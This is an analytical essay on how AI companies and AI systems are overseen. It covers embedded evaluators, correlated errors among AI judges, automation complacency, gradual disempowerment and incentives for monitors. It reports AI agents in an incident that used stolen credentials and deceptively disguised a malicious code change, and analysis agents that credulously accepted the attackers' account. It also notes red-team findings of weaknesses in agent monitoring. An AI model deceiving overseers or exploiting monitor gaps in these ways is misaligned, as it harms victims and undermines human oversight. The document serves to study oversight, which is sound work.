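Apollo's access differs most from an employee's in the terms for talking to staff. Its team can speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages either. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to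 confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

That last rule is defensible, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. Apollo can still use a tip to decide where to look. But its access is limited, so it may be unable to look there, and the tips that the company would rather not confirm are likely to be among the most valuable.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*,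 OpenAI says assessors get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data. This is much more access than outsiders usually get, but less than Altman promised in September.

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. Another, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondering why they had to after Altman's promise. All three say the company is retreating from that promise. According to Mowshowitz, the company says it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

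The public record doesn't show whether the dismissals were justified. A company needs to enforce limits on what its employees disclose, and former employees may have reasons to think badly of it. But other employees now know that colleagues who dealt with outside investigators lost their jobs over what they shared. Some may tell the assessors less as a result, which would harm assessments that depend partly on what staff volunteer.

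### What the evaluators can tell the public

Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said evaluators should have editorial independence. But two people told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic had apparently become more flexible by 8 October, and it announced METR's terms a week later.

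Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information and wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

Reuters also learned of two proposals for protecting secrets. One was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, which would make it harder to hold the private staff interviews METR had asked for. The other would stop an evaluator from being embedded at two companies at once. This would reduce leaks, but an evaluator with only one company to evaluate has more to lose if that company makes her leave.

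METR's reports so far give some idea of how independent it is. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access over the following months, which is the opposite of what happened to strict auditors in Gujarat.

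METR used that access for about 11 weeks to study internal data and interview employees, and the results appeared on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

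A company that controlled its evaluator would hardly have allowed these conclusions, but readers can't check them. METR had given Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but it still thought that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

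Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about. This may well be right, but Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding almost anything important about its research, and outsiders have no way to tell whether it is using that reason well or badly.

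McCandlish added that this work had started earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluation. So these reports can't show how the October terms work in practice. METR had published nothing from the embedded team by 5 November, the latest date in METR's *Updates*.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, while admitting that the parallel isn't perfect. The two differ on almost every point that the earlier evidence suggests is important:

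| | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | A public agency | Anthropic |
| Who pays them? | The agency, in the OCC's case from fees that banks must pay | METR, from donations |
| Who moves them on? | The agency | METR; no fixed term reported |
| Who can compel access? | The agency, by law | Nobody |
| Who can publish? | The agency, but it keeps most findings confidential | METR, subject to redactions |
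| Who can order changes? | The agency | Nobody outside Anthropic |

METR publishes more of its findings than bank examiners do. US law keeps a bank's supervisory rating secret, and the public may learn about a problem only when the agency takes formal action or the bank fails. But a bank examiner can be effective without publishing anything, because her agency can order the bank to change. METR's influence depends on other people reading its findings and acting on them, so a redaction weakens METR more than the same secrecy weakens an examiner.

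METR looks more financially independent than the ordinary auditors in Gujarat. It accepts no compensation from the companies it evaluates, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It receives free access and tokens, which are credits for using the models, and METR says it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. These fees do less harm than the plants' payments did in Gujarat, since a bank that dislikes a report can't refuse to pay, although it can sometimes switch supervisors by changing its charter.

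*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, largely because it has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

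METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and people who understand advanced AI well enough to evaluate it will often know others who build it. But the study of state and federal supervisors found a large difference in leniency and no sign of self-interest. Refusing payment doesn't protect METR against that kind of influence. Its record of criticism doesn't fully establish its independence either, because evaluators may share the assumptions of the people they criticise.

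CNA's and Clubic's accounts of METR's terms mention no limit on how long the same six people can stay, and a long stay could lead them to adopt the views of the organisation they inspect. OpenAI's assessors are unlikely to do so in six weeks, but that is also too short to learn much about a large company. An assessor on a short contract also has to hope for another, as Transluce presumably does for the follow-on assessment that it and OpenAI intend for early 2027.

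The number of inspectors matters too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news of the week, since companies rarely volunteer for such scrutiny. They could both be right. A small team can find real faults in the areas it has time to examine. In one exercise, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. But a small team can't say much about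 the areas it didn't examine.

Bank examiners also have a rulebook, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. She argues that outsiders need to see the evidence because they can't develop standards from evaluators' private judgements. The Gujarat experiment supports her concern, because its auditors measured something simple and the researchers could catch false reports by having a second engineer repeat the measurement. If Anthropic redacts the main evidence, nobody outside can similarly check METR's judgement about how fast AI is speeding up research.

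The lack of any power to compel access may be the most important difference. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI at first gave them two days on site. The investigation took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. They praised the access OpenAI ultimately gave them and stood by their findings. They had edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company, and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

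But the evaluators also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators can feel this pressure even if they are honest and nobody is paying them. By contrast, a bank examiner can write a harsh report without worrying that the next bank will refuse to let her in.

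## Can people oversee AI systems that they also rely on?

The people who investigated the Hugging Face incident relied on OpenAI for tools and access. They left most of the reading to AI agents running on the same OpenAI model as agents that had taken part in the attack. Officials in the licensing office are in a similar but milder position, because the company's model drafts their reports.

Relying on AI can harm oversight if the tool makes the same mistakes as the system under review, if the overseer loses her skill or stops paying attention, or if someone else can take the tool away. But AI also lets an overseer examine far more than she could alone, so she might still be better off using it.

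### Shared mistakes

Suppose three reviewers check a company's safety records and each misses 10% of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the faults, or 0.1%. But suppose they share one judgement on half of the faults, perhaps because they use the same software. They then all miss 10% of that half and 0.1% of the other half, or 5.05% overall. Out of 1,000 faults, all three would miss about 50, compared with one if their mistakes were independent.

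Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each is as accurate as before. Hiring more reviewers who use the same software wouldn't solve it, because even ten of them would all miss the same 5% of faults. Adding one reviewer who misses 30% of faults, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the others', would reduce the share that everyone misses to about 1.5%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much AI models' mistakes overlap. It would be misleading just to count how often two models agree, because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), allows for this:

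CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of five-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. When both were wrong, they would pick the same one of the four wrong options a quarter of the time, which adds 1% and makes the expected agreement 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of the questions, they exceed the expected agreement by 0.14 out of a possible 0.35, so their CAPA is 0.4. A CAPA of zero means they agree as often as independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so that a near tie doesn't count as a firm choice.

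Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge whether 39 models' written answers were right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had got 41% of the multiple-choice versions right and the Llama model 51%. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Some of this arose because accurate judges resemble accurate models, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A developer therefore can't avoid favouritism just by stopping models from grading themselves.

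In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. This matters because people are most likely to hand oversight to AI when a system's mistakes become too hard for them to spot. The study can't show that similarity causes the favourable scores. It also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and used models from around 2024.

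Later studies found the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of such cases, although neither company had announced any connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how different a set of models is.

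Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two sets of instructions each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, a panel of any size with that correlation would be worth fewer than five.

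They also tested newer and stronger models on 400 pairs of answers for which they knew the better one:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models from different companies | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

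The three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding the small open models to the six leading ones doubled the amount of independent evidence, but a majority vote of the three strongest models still did best. On a second test, about safety, the leading models were right only about 70% of the time, and the mixed panel of 11 did best. Overseers therefore seem to gain most from varied judges when none of them is very good, which is probably common in work on new risks.

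A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. Weak models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared mistakes clearly did too, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

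*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a new monitor adds nothing if the existing ones, taken together, can already make every distinction it makes. If one sensor shows whether a door is open and another shows whether a window is open, an alarm that rings when either is open gives a guard no new information. Similarly, an overseer who suspects a model of hiding something doesn't get an independent source by asking the same model to explain itself. She would do better with a log that the model can't write to.

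### Skill and attention

A human overseer may provide the independent review that a panel of similar models lacks, but only if she can still do the work and is paying attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

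The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 10.5).

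This was an observational study, so the tool may not have caused the fall. Once the centres had the tool, they randomly chose, by date, which examinations would use it, but they did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors were also busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 examinations, counting those with AI, and they may have hurried. Even with the tool, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it arrived, which suggests that something else had also changed. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to highlight something, which would be a problem of attention and perhaps easier to reverse.

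Pilots have similar trouble with attention. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites simulator studies in which pilots followed the automation's faulty prompts or overlooked problems it had missed. They made errors around 55% of the time even when the information needed to catch the problem was in front of them.

Software developers now do much of their work by supervising agents that write code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about this supervision. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is risky because code can pass its tests and still not work, especially if the same agent wrote the tests. It is also understandable, because reading every line would take up much of the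 time the agent had saved.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and interviews can't show how many faults the developers missed. The study also found that oversight starts before an agent writes any code, when developers set limits on what it can do and work out a plan with it. Some of the effort that used to go into checking code may therefore now go into preventing mistakes.

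Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could affect future models, because companies often train models on people's reactions to them. If tired users approve bad work, training may reward models for producing more of it. They also worry that beginners may never acquire the skills that experienced staff are at risk of losing. An inspectorate might not notice this for years, because senior inspectors who learned the job without AI would still catch the worst mistakes.

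An overseer doesn't need every skill that the work requires. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone who can multiply can check that 89 × 97 is correct. An overseer who could no longer find the factors would be hardly any worse at checking them. By contrast, a lawyer checking a contract for a missing clause has to think of what should be there, much as she would when drafting it.

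An overseer who does need the skill could practise it. The World Economic Forum article notes that pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot, and proposes that people who supervise AI also do some of their work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on automation, suggest rotating overseers and making agents pause at important points. It is uncertain how well these two remedies would work with agents that take hundreds of steps an hour.

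### Tools that someone else controls

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If the transcripts averaged a million words each, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 43 years to read them.

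For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers had agents read the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The report acknowledges that they wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight what mattered most. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers didn't notice these errors for some time, and they expect there are others they never caught.

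The analysis agents also tended to accept the attackers' version of events. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it replied that the first summary may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other attacking agents had approved the change. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

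The second agent didn't work as a check because it ran on the same model and made the same kind of mistake. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. The researchers also couldn't easily have taken the evidence elsewhere, because they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

They also depended on OpenAI for how fast the tool ran and what it would do. The model's safeguards against hacking interfered with their work until OpenAI gave them a way to use it without those safeguards. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them roughly $400,000 of free use. By METR's account the company was generous, but an overseer might not want to rely on the generosity of a company she is investigating.

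Hugging Face had no such help when it investigated the attack on its own systems. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), leading Western models refused to help reconstruct the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and used it to work through more than 17,000 log entries. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it from a particular user.)

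A regulator can also come to use the same tool as the companies it oversees. In May 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the OCC, a US bank regulator, was trying out Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding software weaknesses. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had also paused some examinations of the largest banks' cyber defences to give the banks time to deal with what Mythos had revealed. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said that examiners were still in touch with the banks and that the delay didn't mean less oversight.

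Examiners have good reason to learn about a tool that banks and attackers may both use. Several large banks were also testing their defences with Mythos. If a bank and its examiner both search with the same model, they will probably overlook many of the same weaknesses, and the examiner may take a clean result as confirmation of the bank's. Anthropic had also restricted who could use the model, so an examiner who came to rely on it would need continued permission from a company that isn't a bank and that the OCC doesn't supervise.

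### Gradual disempowerment

Each of these overseers had good reasons for using AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions through a long series of such reasonable choices, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
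2. People keep them this way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these institutions need their work.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose influence of both kinds. A strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a government that lives on taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
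4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one institution spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for rules that let them replace more.
6. If these changes reinforce one another, people may permanently lose the power to influence what happens to them, and eventually the means to stay alive.

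Kulveit and colleagues support the second step by noting how much of the economy consists of people working for other people. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. They expect competition to drive the third step, because a company that keeps strict human oversight would fall behind one that lets AI decide. People might not notice or object. They could grow richer through investments or welfare payments even as they lost their say in what the economy produced.

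The second step is open to doubt, because institutions also look after people whose work they don't need. Many countries pay generous pensions to people who will never work again. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that the workers who fund the pensions expect to receive one themselves. But then laws, votes and expectations help protect people, and these may not disappear as soon as people stop being useful. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, although many other governments that live on oil have little need to consult their citizens. But Norway already had strong institutions and still needed its workers, so its example is only partly reassuring.

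Anyone making this argument also has to explain why the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that gradual disempowerment is possible but point out that delegation alone doesn't amount to it. People may still have the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A town that hires a contractor to run its buses still controls them if it can end the contract and find another operator. If the town has sold the depot and its last transport manager has retired, it may have the legal right to end the contract but no practical way to do so.

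This objection replaces a prediction about civilisation with questions people can ask about particular institutions. It leaves much of the argument unanswered, because Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken exactly these safeguards. Nobody has yet observed an economy that doesn't need people, so the evidence for the later steps is indirect. The argument is more convincing as a reason to monitor whether people can still reverse their decisions to delegate than as a forecast that they won't be able to.

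### Do overseers need comparable minds?

People might keep every legal power over AI and still be unable to use those powers sensibly. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume, usually implicitly, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens have to be able to follow officials' reasons, recognise arbitrary interference, and judge whether an authority has served them well. A legislature can safely delegate to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, assess the results and take the power back.

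Rost applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent AI with limited authority over people. The tests cover legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the AI, whether they can contest its decisions, whether it stays within its mandate, and whether the arrangement holds up under stress. The case fails four. Rost thinks better institutions could probably keep the AI within its mandate and make the arrangement more robust, but couldn't make its reasons understandable to the public or give people effective control over something permanently more capable than they are. Rost also expects the tests to stop working as separate safeguards, because each depends on people's ability to understand the AI. A court, a legislature and a newspaper that all failed to understand it would not provide three independent checks.

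In this thought experiment an AI governs people, but people who try to govern an AI face a similar problem. An overseer doesn't have to be as clever as the system she oversees, and can be much less capable if its work has quick and measurable results. Patients who couldn't perform surgery can still choose a surgeon by looking at how earlier patients fared. This works when results are visible, arrive soon enough and don't depend on the surgeon's own account of them. Checking can also be much easier than doing. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easier than finding those factors. Rost's argument therefore applies best to decisions whose results take decades to appear or that nobody can check independently, such as advice on how to reorganise an economy.

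### When AI leaves the overseer better off

METR's researchers thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of their analysis agents' errors. They also said that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. It is therefore fair to compare an AI tool with what an overseer could do alone, and by that standard even a mediocre tool can be a large improvement.

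Suppose the licensing office receives 10,000 incident records, of which 500 describe serious failures, and its officials have time to read 200. If they choose the 200 at random and recognise nine in ten serious failures among them, they will find about nine. A model that reads all 10,000 and recognises only six in ten serious failures will find 300.

But suppose 50 of the 500 failures are of a kind the model never recognises, perhaps because it would have made the same mistake. Running the model again won't find them, and neither will officials who read only the records it flags. If the officials read 200 records at random, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one, which may be enough to start a search for the rest. The office does best if the model reads everything and the officials still read some records it didn't select.

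How much the office gains then depends partly on whether it can use models that make different mistakes. It can test this by running several models on old cases whose outcomes it knows and seeing which errors they share, which it can't tell from the companies' names. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this purpose. If the company allows only its own model to read the records, the office loses this protection and has to rely more on its random sample.

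The officials also need to be able to recognise a serious failure without help. If years of approving the model's summaries have reduced the share of serious failures they recognise from nine in ten to three in ten, they will find far fewer in the sample and may conclude that the model is missing very little. They can practise and check themselves by writing down their own view of a record before they see the model's. This takes time, so busy officials will be tempted to read the model's answer first.

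Finally, the office needs a way to keep working if the company withdraws the model, changes it or limits its use. Hugging Face could carry on because it was able to run another model on its own machines. The office would have to try its replacement on real records for an ordinary week, rather than wait until it has just suspended the licence. Officials might find that the replacement can't open many of the files, or that they no longer remember how to write a report without a draft from the model.

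## Who oversees the overseers?

If the officials in the licensing office got too busy to check the model's work, people outside the office might not notice for years. The legislature could appoint an inspector to check on the officials. But the inspector could get lazy or too friendly with the officials, so somebody would have to check on the inspector too. This is the regress of oversight, in which each overseer seems to need another, without end.

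The chain of overseers can either stop at one who does the job properly with nobody watching or form a circle in which the overseers check one another.

### An honest guard or a circle of guards

The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), compares two ancient views. The Roman satirist Juvenal told husbands it was useless to have their wives guarded, because they couldn't trust the guards either. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

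Hurwicz thought Glaucon was sometimes right. He used the word "intervenors" for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to discipline others. He believed they were rare but included some judges. A chain of overseers can end with an intervenor or with a machine, such as the spikes that slash a driver's tyres at the wrong exit of a car park, although somebody has to maintain the spikes.

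Somebody has to recognise and appoint intervenors, and may choose badly. Honesty also protects against only some failures. The state bank supervisors who rated banks leniently showed no sign of self-interest, and an incorruptible inspector who learned her standards from the company will still apply the company's standards.

In Hurwicz's circle of three guards, guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Elections can create a similar circle. The police watch the citizens, elected supervisors watch the police, and the citizens can vote the supervisors out. Hurwicz also described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended the bribery with a sting operation. They need not have been intervenors, because the arrests helped their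 careers.

Hurwicz said that having three guards watch each other in a circle works if being watched is enough to make a guard honest. That is a large assumption, since the guards could also agree to split the treasure they are guarding.

### Why enforcers enforce

Part of the answer may lie in how ordinary laws work. In *Laws and Authority* (2016), the economists Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite point out that passing a law doesn't change what anybody can physically do, and that it affects people only by changing what they expect others to do.

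In one hypothetical example, a law requires everyone to pay 12.27% of their income in tax. People pay because they expect judges to jail them if they don't. Judges and jailers do their part because they expect others to reprimand, dismiss or jail them if they refuse. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to act differently. The same behaviour would be an equilibrium even if the legislature had never passed the law, as long as everyone acted as if it had. People in California, for example, kept applying Mexican law long after the United States took the territory from Mexico. Connecticut, by contrast, had a law against selling contraceptives, but merchants sold them openly because they expected nobody to enforce it.

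Basu's *The republic of beliefs* similarly treats politicians, judges and bureaucrats as self-interested players alongside the citizens they govern. This helps explain why good laws often fail. In a 2018 lecture, Basu showed figures indicating that 54% of the cheap grain in India's public distribution system was diverted in 2004–5, and 44% in 2007–8. A stricter law would do little if the officials who had to enforce it expected their colleagues to ignore violations.

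On this view the regress can end, because enforcers and the people they oversee can keep each other in line. But the argument works equally well for bad arrangements. If every official takes bribes and expects any colleague who objects to lose his job, that is an equilibrium too. Mailath and colleagues give the example of the United States imprisoning Japanese Americans and taking their property without due process during the Second World War. The Constitution forbade this, but the courts, including the Supreme Court, acted as if it didn't. Mutual enforcement can therefore sustain honest oversight once it exists, but can't be relied on to produce it.

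### What a guard has to lose

The theory of repeated games gives a simple condition for a guard to stay honest. Suppose her post is worth v a year more to her than the best other job she could get, and somebody offers her a bribe g. If she takes it, she keeps the post this year and loses it from next year on. She values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now. This δ is less than 1 because she may be impatient and because she might have left the post anyway. Taking the bribe therefore costs her δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). She refuses if

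g ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

Suppose v is 10 and the bribe is 50. The guard refuses if δ is 0.9, because she would lose 90, but accepts if δ is 0.8, because she would lose only 40. Her loss equals the bribe when δ is about 0.83. A guard who is about to retire has almost nothing to lose, whatever her salary.

These figures assume that someone is certain to catch her. If the chance of being caught is only a half, her expected loss at a δ of 0.9 falls to 45, and she takes the bribe. The figures also assume that whoever catches her reports her, but that person may be open to bribes too. A thief who approaches only one of Hurwicz's three guards must offer more than 90. If he approaches all three together, nobody is left to report them and none of them expects to lose anything, so a bribe of 50 split three ways might be enough.

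*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that rewarding guards who report one another gets more expensive with each level of oversight. Suppose an inspector earns 100 for reporting a fault. She might invent faults to earn it, so invented reports must be fined. If a second inspector exposes four out of five of them, the fine must be at least 125 to make inventing them unprofitable. But the first inspector would then pay up to 125 to keep the second one quiet, so the second must earn at least 125 for exposing her. This reward tempts the second inspector to invent accusations, so a third inspector is needed, and so on. The reward grows by a quarter at each level and exceeds 900 after ten levels.

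Strulovici proves that purely self-interested monitors will never investigate truthfully if detection is imperfect, neighbours in the chain can bribe each other, and rewards have an upper limit, however high. Losing a good job counts as a fine in this argument, so high salaries don't avoid the problem. An honest monitor a few levels up would avoid it, because she doesn't have to be paid to tell the truth. Strulovici also doubts that Hurwicz's circle would work, since each guard has some indirect power over the guard who watches him. The result suggests that intervenors are necessary rather than just helpful, at least where bribes are easy to arrange.

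### Monitors who stop looking

An overseer can fail by not looking, even if she takes no bribes. This is most tempting when oversight works well. If an inspector's visits deter every fault, she can report "no faults" without visiting and always be right, so she has no reason to visit. Once the company realises this, it no longer has a reason to prevent faults.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) illustrates the problem with Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, who counts the till each night and reports whether it matches the bills. If Ann pays Bob a fixed wage, he gets paid even if he doesn't count. If she pays him extra for finding a mismatch, he can invent one. In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money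 to know which answer will earn his wage.

The payments follow from how often Ann does this. Suppose that each check costs the monitor 1 and that 5% of cases contain a planted fault. Rahman's formula pays 1/0.05, or 20, for catching a planted fault, and 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for correctly passing a case without one. Over 100 cases, the monitor can expect:

| What the monitor does | Pay for 5 planted cases | Pay for 95 other cases | Cost of checking | Total |
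|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything and reports truthfully | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Passes everything unchecked | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reports a fault in everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At these rates she is just willing to check, and at slightly higher rates she would do better by checking. If the reward for a catch were below 20, she would do better to pass everything. A false alarm costs her the 1.05 she would have earned for a correct pass, and if it cost less, she would do better to report faults everywhere. Ann could get the same result by paying nothing for a correct pass and fining her 1.05 for a false alarm, because only the difference between the two amounts matters.

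The reward for a catch rises as planted faults become rarer. It is 100 if Ann plants faults in 1% of cases, so an employer who can't pay more than 50 has to plant them in at least 2%. Planting faults can also be expensive, for example if it means telling somebody to do a job badly.

It is common to test overseers by staging situations they are supposed to handle. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage scanners' screens and smuggles weapons past its own inspectors. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they hand them in.

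The scheme works only if the monitor doesn't know which cases contain planted faults, but the worker who commits them on instruction could tell her. Rahman admits that the contract is vulnerable to this kind of collusion. He describes a version that gives the worker no reason to volunteer the information, but the monitor could still buy it from the worker.

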